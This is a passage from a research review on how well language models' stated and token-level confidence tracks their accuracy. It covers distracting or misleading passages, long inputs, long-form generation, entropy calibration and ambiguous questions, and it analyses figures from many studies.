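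| Model | Accuracy, no options | Accuracy, options | ECE, no options | ECE, options | Confidence at most, no options | Confidence at most, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 0.810 | 0.361 | 86% | 80% |
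| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 85% | 82% |

Stated confidence seems to have been roughly 80% for all six models, both with and without the options, but the options raised accuracy by about 40 points. This improved calibration by bringing accuracy closer to stated confidence.

In Chhikara's tests, larger models were harder to distract, measured by the share of their right answers they lost when they saw the options. GPT-4o lost 137 of about 1,520, or 9%, while GPT-4o mini lost 109 of about 366, or 30%. GPT-4 Turbo also lost 9%, and the three smallest models lost 28% to 30%. Chhikara instead concludes that larger models are more easily distracted. Among GPT-4o's answers that changed between right and wrong, 8% changed for the worse, compared with 4% to 6% for the other models, but GPT-4o had far more right answers to lose.

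### One good passage and two bad ones

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise by giving models a question with a "gold" passage, which supports the correct answer, and then adding two other passages of a single type. The added passages were irrelevant, misleading (which the researchers call counterfactual) or related, meaning on the same topic but without the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all three types. The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

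Adding irrelevant or related passages raised the models' mean stated confidence. Adding misleading passages left it about the same but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 30 points. Because confidence hardly changed, most of that increase must come from lower accuracy.

Liu and colleagues give the increase in ECE as 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, but these figures must be percentage points. With the gold passage alone, the DeepSeek model's ECE was 0.079 on one of the two datasets and 0.144 on the other. A relative increase of 35% would have left both below 0.2, but with misleading passages they were between 0.29 and 0.53. The unit of the reported changes in AUROC is less clear, so the table below gives the AUROC scores themselves. Each score is the DeepSeek model's average over four datasets and, where there were three passages, over three positions of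 the gold passage.

| Passages in the input | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two related | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two misleading | 0.491 | 0.494 |

With misleading passages, confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUROC was below 0.4, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence. The order of the passages had little effect on calibration, with an average ECE of 0.51 when the gold passage came first and 0.46 when it came last.

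Irrelevant and related text did much less harm, probably less than Liu and colleagues suggest when they call the degradation obvious. ECE rose by only one or two points. AUROC fell by about five points, but all of that drop came from Bamboogle, a dataset of only 125 questions. When a model answers most of a small dataset correctly, a few wrong answers can change AUROC a lot. On the other three datasets, average AUROC was 0.62 whether the gold passage appeared alone, with irrelevant passages or with related ones. The test was also fairly easy, since the input was short and one passage answered the question.

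One of the study's examples shows that a model can point out a conflict between passages and still report high confidence. The question was which planet an alien character from *The Simpsons* comes from. The gold passage named Rigel VII, and the two misleading passages named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama wrote that the passages conflicted, then answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. Because the three passages gave three different answers, its confidence should have been about 33% unless it had some other reason to prefer one of them.

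Models can still be better calibrated with retrieval than without it. When Liu and colleagues used passages from a real search of Wikipedia, average ECE for four models ranged from 0.42 to 0.52, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 with no passages. They suggest that retrieved text may help a model recognize what it doesn't know. Retrieval could also have lowered ECE just by making more answers correct.

### When the passages contain no answer

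In one case from the same study, confidence seems to fall as it should. Llama's average ECE was 0.54 with no passages and 0.27 when every passage was irrelevant. Irrelevant passages can't supply answers, so accuracy probably didn't rise much, and the most likely explanation is that the model's stated confidence fell. AUROC also rose, from 0.59 to 0.74. The two tests probably used different prompts, but in the tests with real retrieval, changing the prompt moved this model's ECE by only about 0.05. ECE improved on three of the four datasets but got worse on the yes-or-no questions.

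When every passage was misleading, Llama's ECE was 0.78 and its AUROC was 0.42. So the model's confidence responded appropriately to passages that obviously didn't help, but not to passages that supplied a wrong answer.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found the same contrast in whether models answer at all. Setiawan asked three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five passages ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one was a gold passage with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one. For a question about who sang a song, for example, the passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn but was otherwise unchanged. The prompt told the models to use only the passages and to abstain if these did not contain enough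 information.

When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted answer. Telling the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient before deciding reduced the average only to 37.8%.

These answers may not all be failures. The instructions were to answer from the passages, one passage supplied an answer, and no other passage contradicted it, so the models arguably did what was required. They also had little knowledge to check the passage against, since they got only 12% of these questions right without any passages. Setiawan argues that the prompt makes a model check whether the passages are sufficient, and that a fluent false passage is sufficient.

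A model with little relevant knowledge can still check a passage for signs that something is wrong. The models abstained on 82% of misleading cases from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, but on only 52% of those from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a chain often makes the chain inconsistent, which is easier to detect than a simple falsehood. When the models also answered from memory and abstained if the two answers conflicted, the share of misleading cases they answered fell to 13.3%. But the share of questions they answered from good passages also fell, from 79% to 33%, because their memory was so often wrong.

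The ECE figures in this study are not comparable with the others here because the study counts an abstention as correct whenever the passages are missing or misleading. A model that rightly abstains and reports 10% confidence because it has no answer therefore looks severely underconfident.

### A red herring in an economics exam

Irrelevant text can do more damage when a problem takes many steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but was not needed and did not change the answer. The red herrings added a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226, so length alone is unlikely to explain their effect. Each model answered every version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one.

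Across 45,402 scored answers, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4.

Reasoning gave no detectable protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, those that can reason but don't by default lost 12.8, and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. These differences are well within the noise, and only five models had no reasoning mode. Reasoning could still help a little, but this experiment was too small to detect it.

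The study's title goes beyond what Akimitsu measured. In a separate conversation, each model was told to rate the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, but the models were never asked how confident they were in their answers. Ratings were on average 0.18 points lower for the versions with a red herring (p = 0.071, 95% interval about −0.38 to +0.02), so there may be no effect. Even a clear effect would not establish greater confidence in the answers, because a model can rate a problem as easy, work through it and then report low confidence in its answer.

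Difficulty ratings can have some value as a warning sign. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that ratings of effort often predicted failure better than confidence did. But in the economics exam, difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.185) even before the red herring was added. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that models did not rate the altered problems as harder, even though they failed them more often.

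The red herring reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest-rated quarter compared with 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arose because, in 42% of the cases in the hardest quarter, the model had never solved the clean problem, so its accuracy could not fall. When Akimitsu kept only problems that a model had solved at least half the time, the trend was about half as steep and no longer statistically significant.

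The repeated answers are closer to a measure of confidence than the difficulty ratings are. Akimitsu scored how often each model kept the same answer over its five attempts, and the average stayed near 0.87 with and without the red herring. Among models that reason by default, the score fell by 1.5 points while accuracy fell by 11. The score rose slightly among models without a reasoning mode. Anyone using it to measure confidence would have missed nearly all the loss of accuracy. The usual agreement method might do better, because it samples answers with some randomness, whereas these attempts used the least random setting. Still, the result shows how irrelevant text can make a model repeat the same error, which agreement can't detect.

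Other outward signs were no more useful. When the models were asked for an explanation, their answers followed from their stated reasoning 86% of the time on clean problems and 85% with the red herring. They also did not use significantly more tokens on the altered problems.

### How irrelevant text shifts token probabilities

Stated confidence is coarse, so small effects of irrelevant text are easier to see in token probabilities. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They added a random passage of encyclopedia text to each question and compared the model's preference between the two answers before and after. They measured this preference with the margin

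$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

which is positive when the model prefers "yes" and moves further from zero as it becomes more certain. The margin with the added text, $m_c$, was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, $m_0$:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object is in a picture, the slope $a$ was 0.55 and the intercept $b$ was −1.05, and the line explained 90% of the variance. The slope shrinks every margin by nearly half, and the intercept pushes every margin towards "no". If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1, the slope and intercept change a model's confidence as follows.

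| Without the text | $m_0$ | $m_c$ | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% yes | 3 | 0.6 | 65% yes |
| 73% yes | 1 | −0.5 | 62% no |
| 73% no | −1 | −1.6 | 83% no |
| 95% no | −3 | −2.7 | 94% no |

The model becomes much less confident in a high-confidence "yes" and somewhat more confident in a low-confidence "no". A "yes" flips to "no" if its original margin was between 0 and $-b/a$ (about 1.9 here), which corresponds to a confidence below 87%.

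Wang and colleagues offer a simple explanation. A language model distributes a fixed amount of attention, meaning the weight that each part of the input gets in its calculations, so added text takes weight away from the image and the question. If the original input keeps a share $\lambda$ of the attention, then approximately

$$m_c \approx \lambda\,m_0 + (1-\lambda)\,m_C$$

where $m_C$ is the margin that the added text contributes. The fitted numbers correspond to $\lambda = 0.55$ and $m_C = -2.33$. On this account, 45% of the result comes from text that has nothing to do with the picture and favours "no" with about 91% confidence. The derivation relies on approximations, but it explains why a random passage can have such a regular effect.

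These shifts in confidence don't match the change in accuracy. LLaVA's accuracy on these questions fell by only 0.7 points, yet confidence in a correct "yes" could drop from 95% to 65%, and confidence in a weak "no" rose without any new evidence. The shift depends on whether the model answers "yes" or "no", whereas a calibrated model's confidence would follow its chance of being right.

Answers flipped most often when their original margins were small, so token-level confidence on a clean input helps predict which answers will stay the same when text is added. Correction methods such as *CaliDist* (2026) and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) use similar links between uncertainty and suggestibility.

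The effect also depends on how the prompt describes the text. On a broader set of image questions, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers when irrelevant text was present, but 42% when the prompt introduced the same kind of text as a caption possibly related to the image. InternVL3-8B changed about 8% of its answers in both cases. The false description makes irrelevant text partly misleading, and some models are much more easily misled by it than others.

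### Larger and newer models

Irrelevant and misleading passages also make larger models less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets, adding a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative", a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 80 without added text to 74 with a random document, 67 with a chat history and 57 with a hard negative.

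These are plain averages of the published scores. Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80%, but they use the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest score. Their largest drop was for an 8-billion-parameter model whose score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its plain average still fell by 45%.

As Lee and colleagues added more distractors, the models' token probabilities became more spread out, meaning the models were less certain of the next token. Confidence can therefore fall under noise, as it should, but this result doesn't show whether it fell enough. The spread of token probabilities doesn't estimate the chance that the final answer is right, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy.

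A convincing false passage can also override what a large model knows. *Task Matters* (2025) found that passages conflicting with a model's knowledge lowered accuracy even on tasks that needed only that knowledge, though implausible passages did less harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted its knowledge. To stay calibrated through that drop, a model would have to lower its mean confidence by about 55 points. The figures cover only accuracy, so they don't show how far GPT-5.2's confidence fell.

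Newer models also lose accuracy when the evidence is damaged. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that combine text, sound and images or video. They deleted words, added visual noise or muted part of the audio, but kept the questions and correct answers the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84% of questions correctly with intact inputs, 73% after the heaviest word deletion and 74% with the heaviest visual noise. The frontier models of 2026 still lack a calibration test like the one by Liu and colleagues, which presents good and bad passages side by side.

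When the images were very noisy, all fourteen models were less accurate with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't show why. Models may discount text that is obviously broken but rely on text that still looks usable. Similarly, the small models in Setiawan's experiment abstained when the answer was missing but answered when it was false.

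## Does confidence stay accurate in long inputs?

Most of the irrelevant passages discussed so far were only a few words or paragraphs long. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and people fill that space with contracts, patient records and old conversations. Accuracy usually falls as the input grows, but confidence doesn't seem to, and in the most direct experiment it rose. None of the studies below plots expected calibration error (ECE) against input length, so they don't show how badly calibrated models become.

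### The same problem after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave reasoning models the same problems in four settings: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and in the same message as a second problem.

The Shakespeare setting isolates the effect of length unusually well. The problem and its difficulty stay the same, and the problem always comes last, where the model can easily find it. The model needs nothing from the plays, so it can't overlook evidence in them. The table shows the results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

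| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

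With text from Shakespeare added to the prompt, all five models reasoned less and lost about 6 points of accuracy on average. On an easier set of problems, a few hundred added tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer texts cut it by about half. The two models tested with olympiad lemmas and their proofs instead of Shakespeare did about as badly.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash made the largest cut, 74%, when it answered graduate-level science questions after another conversation turn, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 percentage points of accuracy after the plays. Rodionov and colleagues also examined 30 olympiad problems and found that two models lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones. In the one case where reasoning didn't get shorter, Kimi K2 wrote slightly more on the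 olympiad problems after an earlier turn.

Accuracy fell most, by 10 to 20 points, when the models had to solve two olympiad problems at once. But a second problem adds work as well as text, so this drop is weaker evidence about the effect of length.

### Models stop checking sooner

Qwen3-32B reasoned less when a problem followed a long text, and about nine-tenths of the reduction came after its first candidate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it reached that answer after an average of 797 tokens when the problem stood alone and 698 when the problem followed a long text, a 12% drop. It then wrote another 2,624 tokens in the first case and 1,677 in the second, a 36% drop.

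In that later stretch, a model rechecks its steps and tries alternatives. Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to these behaviors, so losing them could hurt calibration as well as accuracy.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether long irrelevant text makes a model stop reasoning sooner directly, or only by leading it to write a different solution that needs less checking. They took nearly finished reasoning, removed its last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of text in front of the problem. The model finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The share of continuations containing the word "but" fell from 46% to 20%, and the share containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. Because the reasoning before the cut was the same, the added text itself must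 have made the model stop sooner.

The model did not seem confused. It rarely mentioned the plays, and when it did, it called them irrelevant and moved on.

### Identical reasoning, higher confidence

Rodionov and colleagues used the same method to test confidence. They again removed the last 64 tokens of the reasoning, but this time they inserted a sentence in which the model rates its partial solution on the ten-class scale. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B chose the top rating, "Almost certain", on MATH-500.

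| Setting in which the model wrote the reasoning | Rated with no added text | Rated after 128 irrelevant tokens | Rated after 16,000 irrelevant tokens | Rated after another turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After a long text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After another turn | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Within each row, the reasoning stays the same and only the irrelevant text around it changes, so the quality of the solution can't explain the differences. The rise from 62.0% to 90.4% therefore shows that this model's stated confidence depends on how much irrelevant text it is given.

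The first column shows that, when rating with no added text, the model gave lower ratings to reasoning it had written after a long text than to reasoning it had written about the problem alone, possibly because the former lacked checks. But a model working in a long input also rates its reasoning in that input. Under those conditions, the model gave the top rating to 85.4% of its solutions and was more confident than on the bare problem, even though it had checked its work less.

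Rodionov and colleagues did not compare the ratings with accuracy, so this still isn't a measurement of calibration. If the last 64 tokens rarely change the answer, accuracy is nearly the same in each setting and can't match two different average confidences. The model must then be miscalibrated in at least one setting, but the test doesn't show which. MATH-500 is easy for current models, and even the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gets 95% of it right, so Qwen3-32B may have been underconfident on the bare problems. In that case, the irrelevant text would have improved its calibration by accident.

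The change is also smaller than it looks, because the model nearly always chose one of the top two classes, 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. If each answer is counted at the midpoint of its class, mean confidence rose only from about 91% to 94%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly wrote 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which raises the mean by about 0.05 points. Confidence also rose when the model rated only the first half of its reasoning, with the share of top ratings going from 38.0% to 57.8%.

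Accuracy fell by about 6 points on the harder olympiad set. If confidence also rose by 3 points there, overconfidence would grow by about 9 points, two-thirds of it from lost accuracy. This calculation combines results from different models and problem sets, so it is only an illustration.

### Getting the model to check again

If models lose accuracy because they stop checking, telling them to check should help. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the olympiad solutions that two models had written after the long text. The models then continued with the long text either kept or removed.

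| Olympiad accuracy | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| After the long text | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Told to check, text still there | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Told to check, text removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

Checking their answers recovered little of the models' lost accuracy while the irrelevant text remained. Once the text was gone, Gemma regained most of it, but Qwen didn't. A one-point difference is only four problems, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Both models also wrote more while checking when the text was gone, which suggests that irrelevant text makes checking less thorough as well as less frequent.

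A prompt demanding maximum effort had mixed results. Gemma and Qwen regained 3 to 4 points after the long text, about half of what they had lost, though Qwen's reasoning did not get longer. gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more but lost another 2 points. Its reasoning was still 51% shorter than on the bare problem, the same reduction as with the ordinary prompt.

Rodionov and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on examples, most of which included up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation. Adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare made the model's reasoning on MATH-500 29% shorter before this training and only 2% shorter afterwards. The accuracy loss from the added text shrank much less, from 3.1 to 2.3 points. With 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the loss grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points. The model had learned to reason at close to its usual length, but the extra reasoning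 recovered little or none of the lost accuracy. None of these tests measured confidence, so it remains unclear whether more checking would also lower confidence.

### Longer document sets and invented answers

Unlike with a block of Shakespeare, a model given an ordinary long input has to find something in it. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on sets of documents generated from a database, so that a program could check every answer. Some questions asked about entities that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. The right response is to say that the information isn't there, and Roig counts any other answer as a fabrication.

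Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 were less accurate at the longer length, with a median change of −10.4 points. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, did very badly at both lengths. Fabrication rose in 19 models and fell in seven. The table gives five of the eleven models that Roig also tested at 200,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy at 32K | Accuracy at 128K | Accuracy at 200K | Fabrication at 32K | Fabrication at 128K | Fabrication at 200K |
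|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94% | 88% | 83% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% | 86% | 38% | 7% | 14% | 72% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86% | 83% | 57% | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 64% | 62% | 29% | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 79% | 60% | 52% | 26% | 31% | 26% |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by an average of 12 points across the 26 models while fabrication rose by 2, so most of the lost accuracy must come from questions that did have an answer. These figures don't support Roig's claim that fabrication drives much of the loss. Fabrication matters more at 200,000 tokens, where the eleven models' rates were a median of 11 points higher than at 32,000. The models differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next started with the same fabrication rate, but by 200,000 tokens GLM 4.6's was more than six times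 as high.

Roig didn't ask models for their confidence. A model that describes a non-existent entity is answering when it should abstain, and Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks whether a model answers or abstains. So rising fabrication is a reason to suspect misplaced confidence, but confirming it would still require comparing confidence with accuracy.

Longer inputs in this study contain more documents, which makes the questions harder, so part of the apparent effect of length is due to difficulty. A model that has to add up a figure across every document has more figures to find and can miss more of them. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 82% at 200,000 on questions about a single document, and from 93% to 61% on questions that combine several documents.

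Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that a long input can lower performance even if the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly. According to the summary by Rodionov and colleagues, this held even in a synthetic setting that forced models to attend only to the relevant tokens. The Shakespeare experiment also suggests that length itself can do harm, since it gave the models nothing to retrieve.

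### Fuller patient records and fewer abstentions

A clinician may have to choose between giving a model a patient's whole history and giving it only the latest visit. Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested this choice in *ClinTraceBench*, using 385 synthetic patient–clinician dialogues based on real hospital records. Their questions included 1,500 about laboratory results and medications that the record does not mention. The table shows how often four models correctly abstained on these questions.

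| Record given | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 69% | 0% | 20% |
| Last visit only | 88% | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| Full dialogue | 70% | 70% | 91% | 75% |
| Timeline table of all visits | 56% | 66% | 48% | 44% |

All four models abstained less often with the full dialogue than with the last visit alone, by 9 to 20 points. In most of the genuine errors with the full dialogue, the model invented a plausible value. Part of the gap arose because the program that marked the replies missed some wordy abstentions. A more lenient program reduced the average gap from 16 points to 9. The same marking problem makes the figures for the condition with no record hard to trust.

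These results don't show that models judge their own knowledge better with a short record, because a model that abstained on every question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. With only the last visit, the models found just 12% to 16% of the laboratory values that the full record contained, compared with 78% to 84% with the whole dialogue. Length alone doesn't explain the results either, because the timeline condenses the same history yet led to even fewer abstentions than the full dialogue. Perhaps models more easily invent a missing value when they see a table full of values, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

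*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz et al., 2026) tested four smaller models (3 to 9 billion parameters) on full and partial histories. The histories averaged about 35,000 tokens, and 286 of the 1,000 questions had a premise the history did not support. The models handled 14.8% of these 286 questions correctly with the full history, 30.7% with only the most recent visits, and 33.5% with a selection of retrieved facts.

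Mistral inflates this contrast because the study counts every failed reply as wrong, and Mistral produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it had the full history. Without Mistral, the averages are 14%, 21% and 24%, so the gap between full and recent histories shrinks from 16 points to 7. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, answering 16.8% of questions correctly with the full history and 8.7% with recent visits. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a second judge only 79% of the time. The overall result is in the same direction as that of *ClinTraceBench*, but the evidence is weaker.

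The study is more useful for separating the effect of length from that of missing evidence. When GLM-4 was given only the most recent visits, its accuracy fell from 84% on questions about the last few visits to 40% on questions whose evidence was more than 20 visits back. The input for the second group was not longer, but it usually left out the relevant visit. Accuracy also fell with distance in three of the four models when a search program picked relevant passages from the whole history. Akinrele and colleagues limited the input to 7,000 tokens in both setups, so growing length can't explain either decline. The search may have missed older passages more often.

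Neither clinical study measured model confidence. Testing whether a long record distorts it would require keeping the question and its evidence fixed, varying only the amount of other material, and measuring both confidence and accuracy at each length.

### When the model writes the long text itself

A long answer also becomes part of the input, because a model generates each token using everything it has already written. Its earlier mistakes can then lead to new ones. Long documents differ in that their contents don't depend on the model. Agents can also compound their own mistakes, since they build on their earlier steps.

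*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark for tracking confidence through a long answer. Its tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output, and replacing every letter of a DNA sequence with its complementary base. Each task has one right answer, so a program can mark it item by item. The researchers tested more than 50 models and measured token-level confidence in each item.

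When confidence was the plain average of the token probabilities, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answer to above 0.5 near the end. The models also made more mistakes later in their answers. An ECE above 0.5 points to overconfidence, because a model can be underconfident by more than 50 points only if it gets more than half its items right.

The marking rule may exaggerate this trend. SALT compares items by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the following letters can be marked wrong even if it translates each of them correctly. When Amit and colleagues realigned the answers to allow for such slips, accuracy rose on every task. Some of the apparent overconfidence late in an answer could therefore come from a single slip much earlier. Such a slip would still matter to someone who needs each value in the correct position.

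Earlier mistakes cause later ones. In the DNA task, the researchers edited what a model had written and had it write the next item again. Planting errors lowered the chance of a correct next item by 23 percentage points on average, while fixing errors raised it by 12. The right letter never depends on earlier output, so the model could have ignored the errors.

Length itself may also reduce accuracy. Amit and colleagues' statistical model predicts that, even when every earlier item is correct, the chance of getting the next one right falls from 92% at the start to about 23% in the longest answers. They call this effect bounded because 95% of the average drop occurs within about the first 67 items, but the effect is still very large. It is also only an association, because they did not vary length experimentally.

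The pattern changes when each score is replaced with the accuracy that similar scores had on other answers from the same model and task, so that ECE is high at the start of the answer and then drops. This is probably because a single correction for the whole answer reflects average accuracy, which is too low for the early items. Corrections for long answers may therefore need to account for each item's position.

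Token-level confidence also ranked individual items poorly. Within a single answer, many models' AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.70. The ranking was better for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix.

### Entropy calibration

Most long texts have no single right answer, so researchers can't mark a story or an essay item by item. They can instead ask whether a model's uncertainty about its own writing matches its uncertainty about human writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages at each step $t$:

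$$H_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat Y_t \mid \hat Y_{<t})\bigr], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y_t \mid Y_{<t})\bigr]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it. $H_t$ is the entropy on text $\hat Y$ that the model wrote, and $L_t$ is the log loss on text $Y$ that people wrote. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss over the whole text.

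Suppose people continue a sentence with word A 70% of the time and word B 30% of the time. If a model gives A a probability of 70%, its entropy and log loss are both 0.61. If it gives A 90%, its entropy is 0.33 but its log loss is 0.76, so it is too certain. If it gives A 60%, its entropy is 0.67 and its log loss is 0.63, so it is slightly too uncertain.

Cao and colleagues found that in base models, which have had no instruction tuning, entropy rises above log loss as the model generates more text. By this measure the models become underconfident, and their text tends to become incoherent. The usual explanation is that a model is trained on human text but has to continue its own. A slightly odd word makes the text so far less familiar to the model, which makes another odd word more likely.

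Larger models barely escape this. For encyclopedia articles and stories, calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error only about 11% smaller. For computer code the power is about −0.3, and the error halves. Cao and colleagues offer a simplified theory in which a model loses its way whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of tokens falls with their rank $i$ as $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of this shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as

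$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. In code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. Both predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but three datasets are too few to confirm the theory.

This underconfidence doesn't contradict the overconfidence in SALT, because SALT checks whether each item is right, while entropy calibration compares two kinds of text without checking either for correctness. The models also differ. SALT tests instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, leaving the largest models with too little. It also raises log loss, meaning the models predict human text less well. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could in theory lower its entropy without raising log loss if it could predict how uncertain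 the rest of the text would be after each possible next token. They describe a procedure for doing so but consider it impractical.

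## What happens when a question has several readings?

A short question without distractors can still be ambiguous, even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. Models often pick one reading without mentioning the others, and their confidence then applies only to the answer under that reading. Confidence is also worse at ranking answers when researchers mix ambiguous questions with clear ones. Calibration on ambiguous questions is harder to establish because studies disagree about what counts as a right answer.

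### Right under whose reading?

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example "When did the series The Office end?" The American version ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003. Suppose askers are evenly split between the two versions, and a model that knows both dates always assumes the American one and answers "2013" with 95% confidence. Under its own reading, the model is always right and slightly underconfident. Across all askers, it is right only half the time, so it is overconfident by 45 points.

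More generally, let $\pi_r$ be the share of askers who mean reading $r$. The chance that an answer $a$ is right for a randomly chosen asker is

$$P(a \text{ is right for the asker}) = \sum_r \pi_r\,P(a \text{ is right} \mid r)$$

If every reading has a different answer, a calibrated model's confidence in an answer can't exceed the share of askers who intend the most common reading, however much the model knows. Many ambiguous questions are less evenly split than the one about The Office. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to Canadian or American dollars, but most askers probably mean American ones. If 90% do, a model that is certain whose face is on the American bill should report 90% confidence in that answer.

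For someone relying on an answer, it matters most whether the answer is correct under the reading the asker intended, but datasets seldom record that reading. Researchers therefore use other marking rules, and the same behaviour can score very differently depending on the rule. The table applies four rules to the model that always answers "2013".

| What counts as right | Share right | Overconfidence at 95% (points) |
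|---|---|---|
| An answer that fits the model's own reading | 100% | −5 |
| An answer that fits any plausible reading | 100% | −5 |
| An answer that fits what the asker meant | 50% | +45 |
| Only asking which version is meant | 0% | +95 |

### Three reasons to be unsure

Ambiguity is one of three common reasons for uncertainty about an answer, and each calls for a different action.

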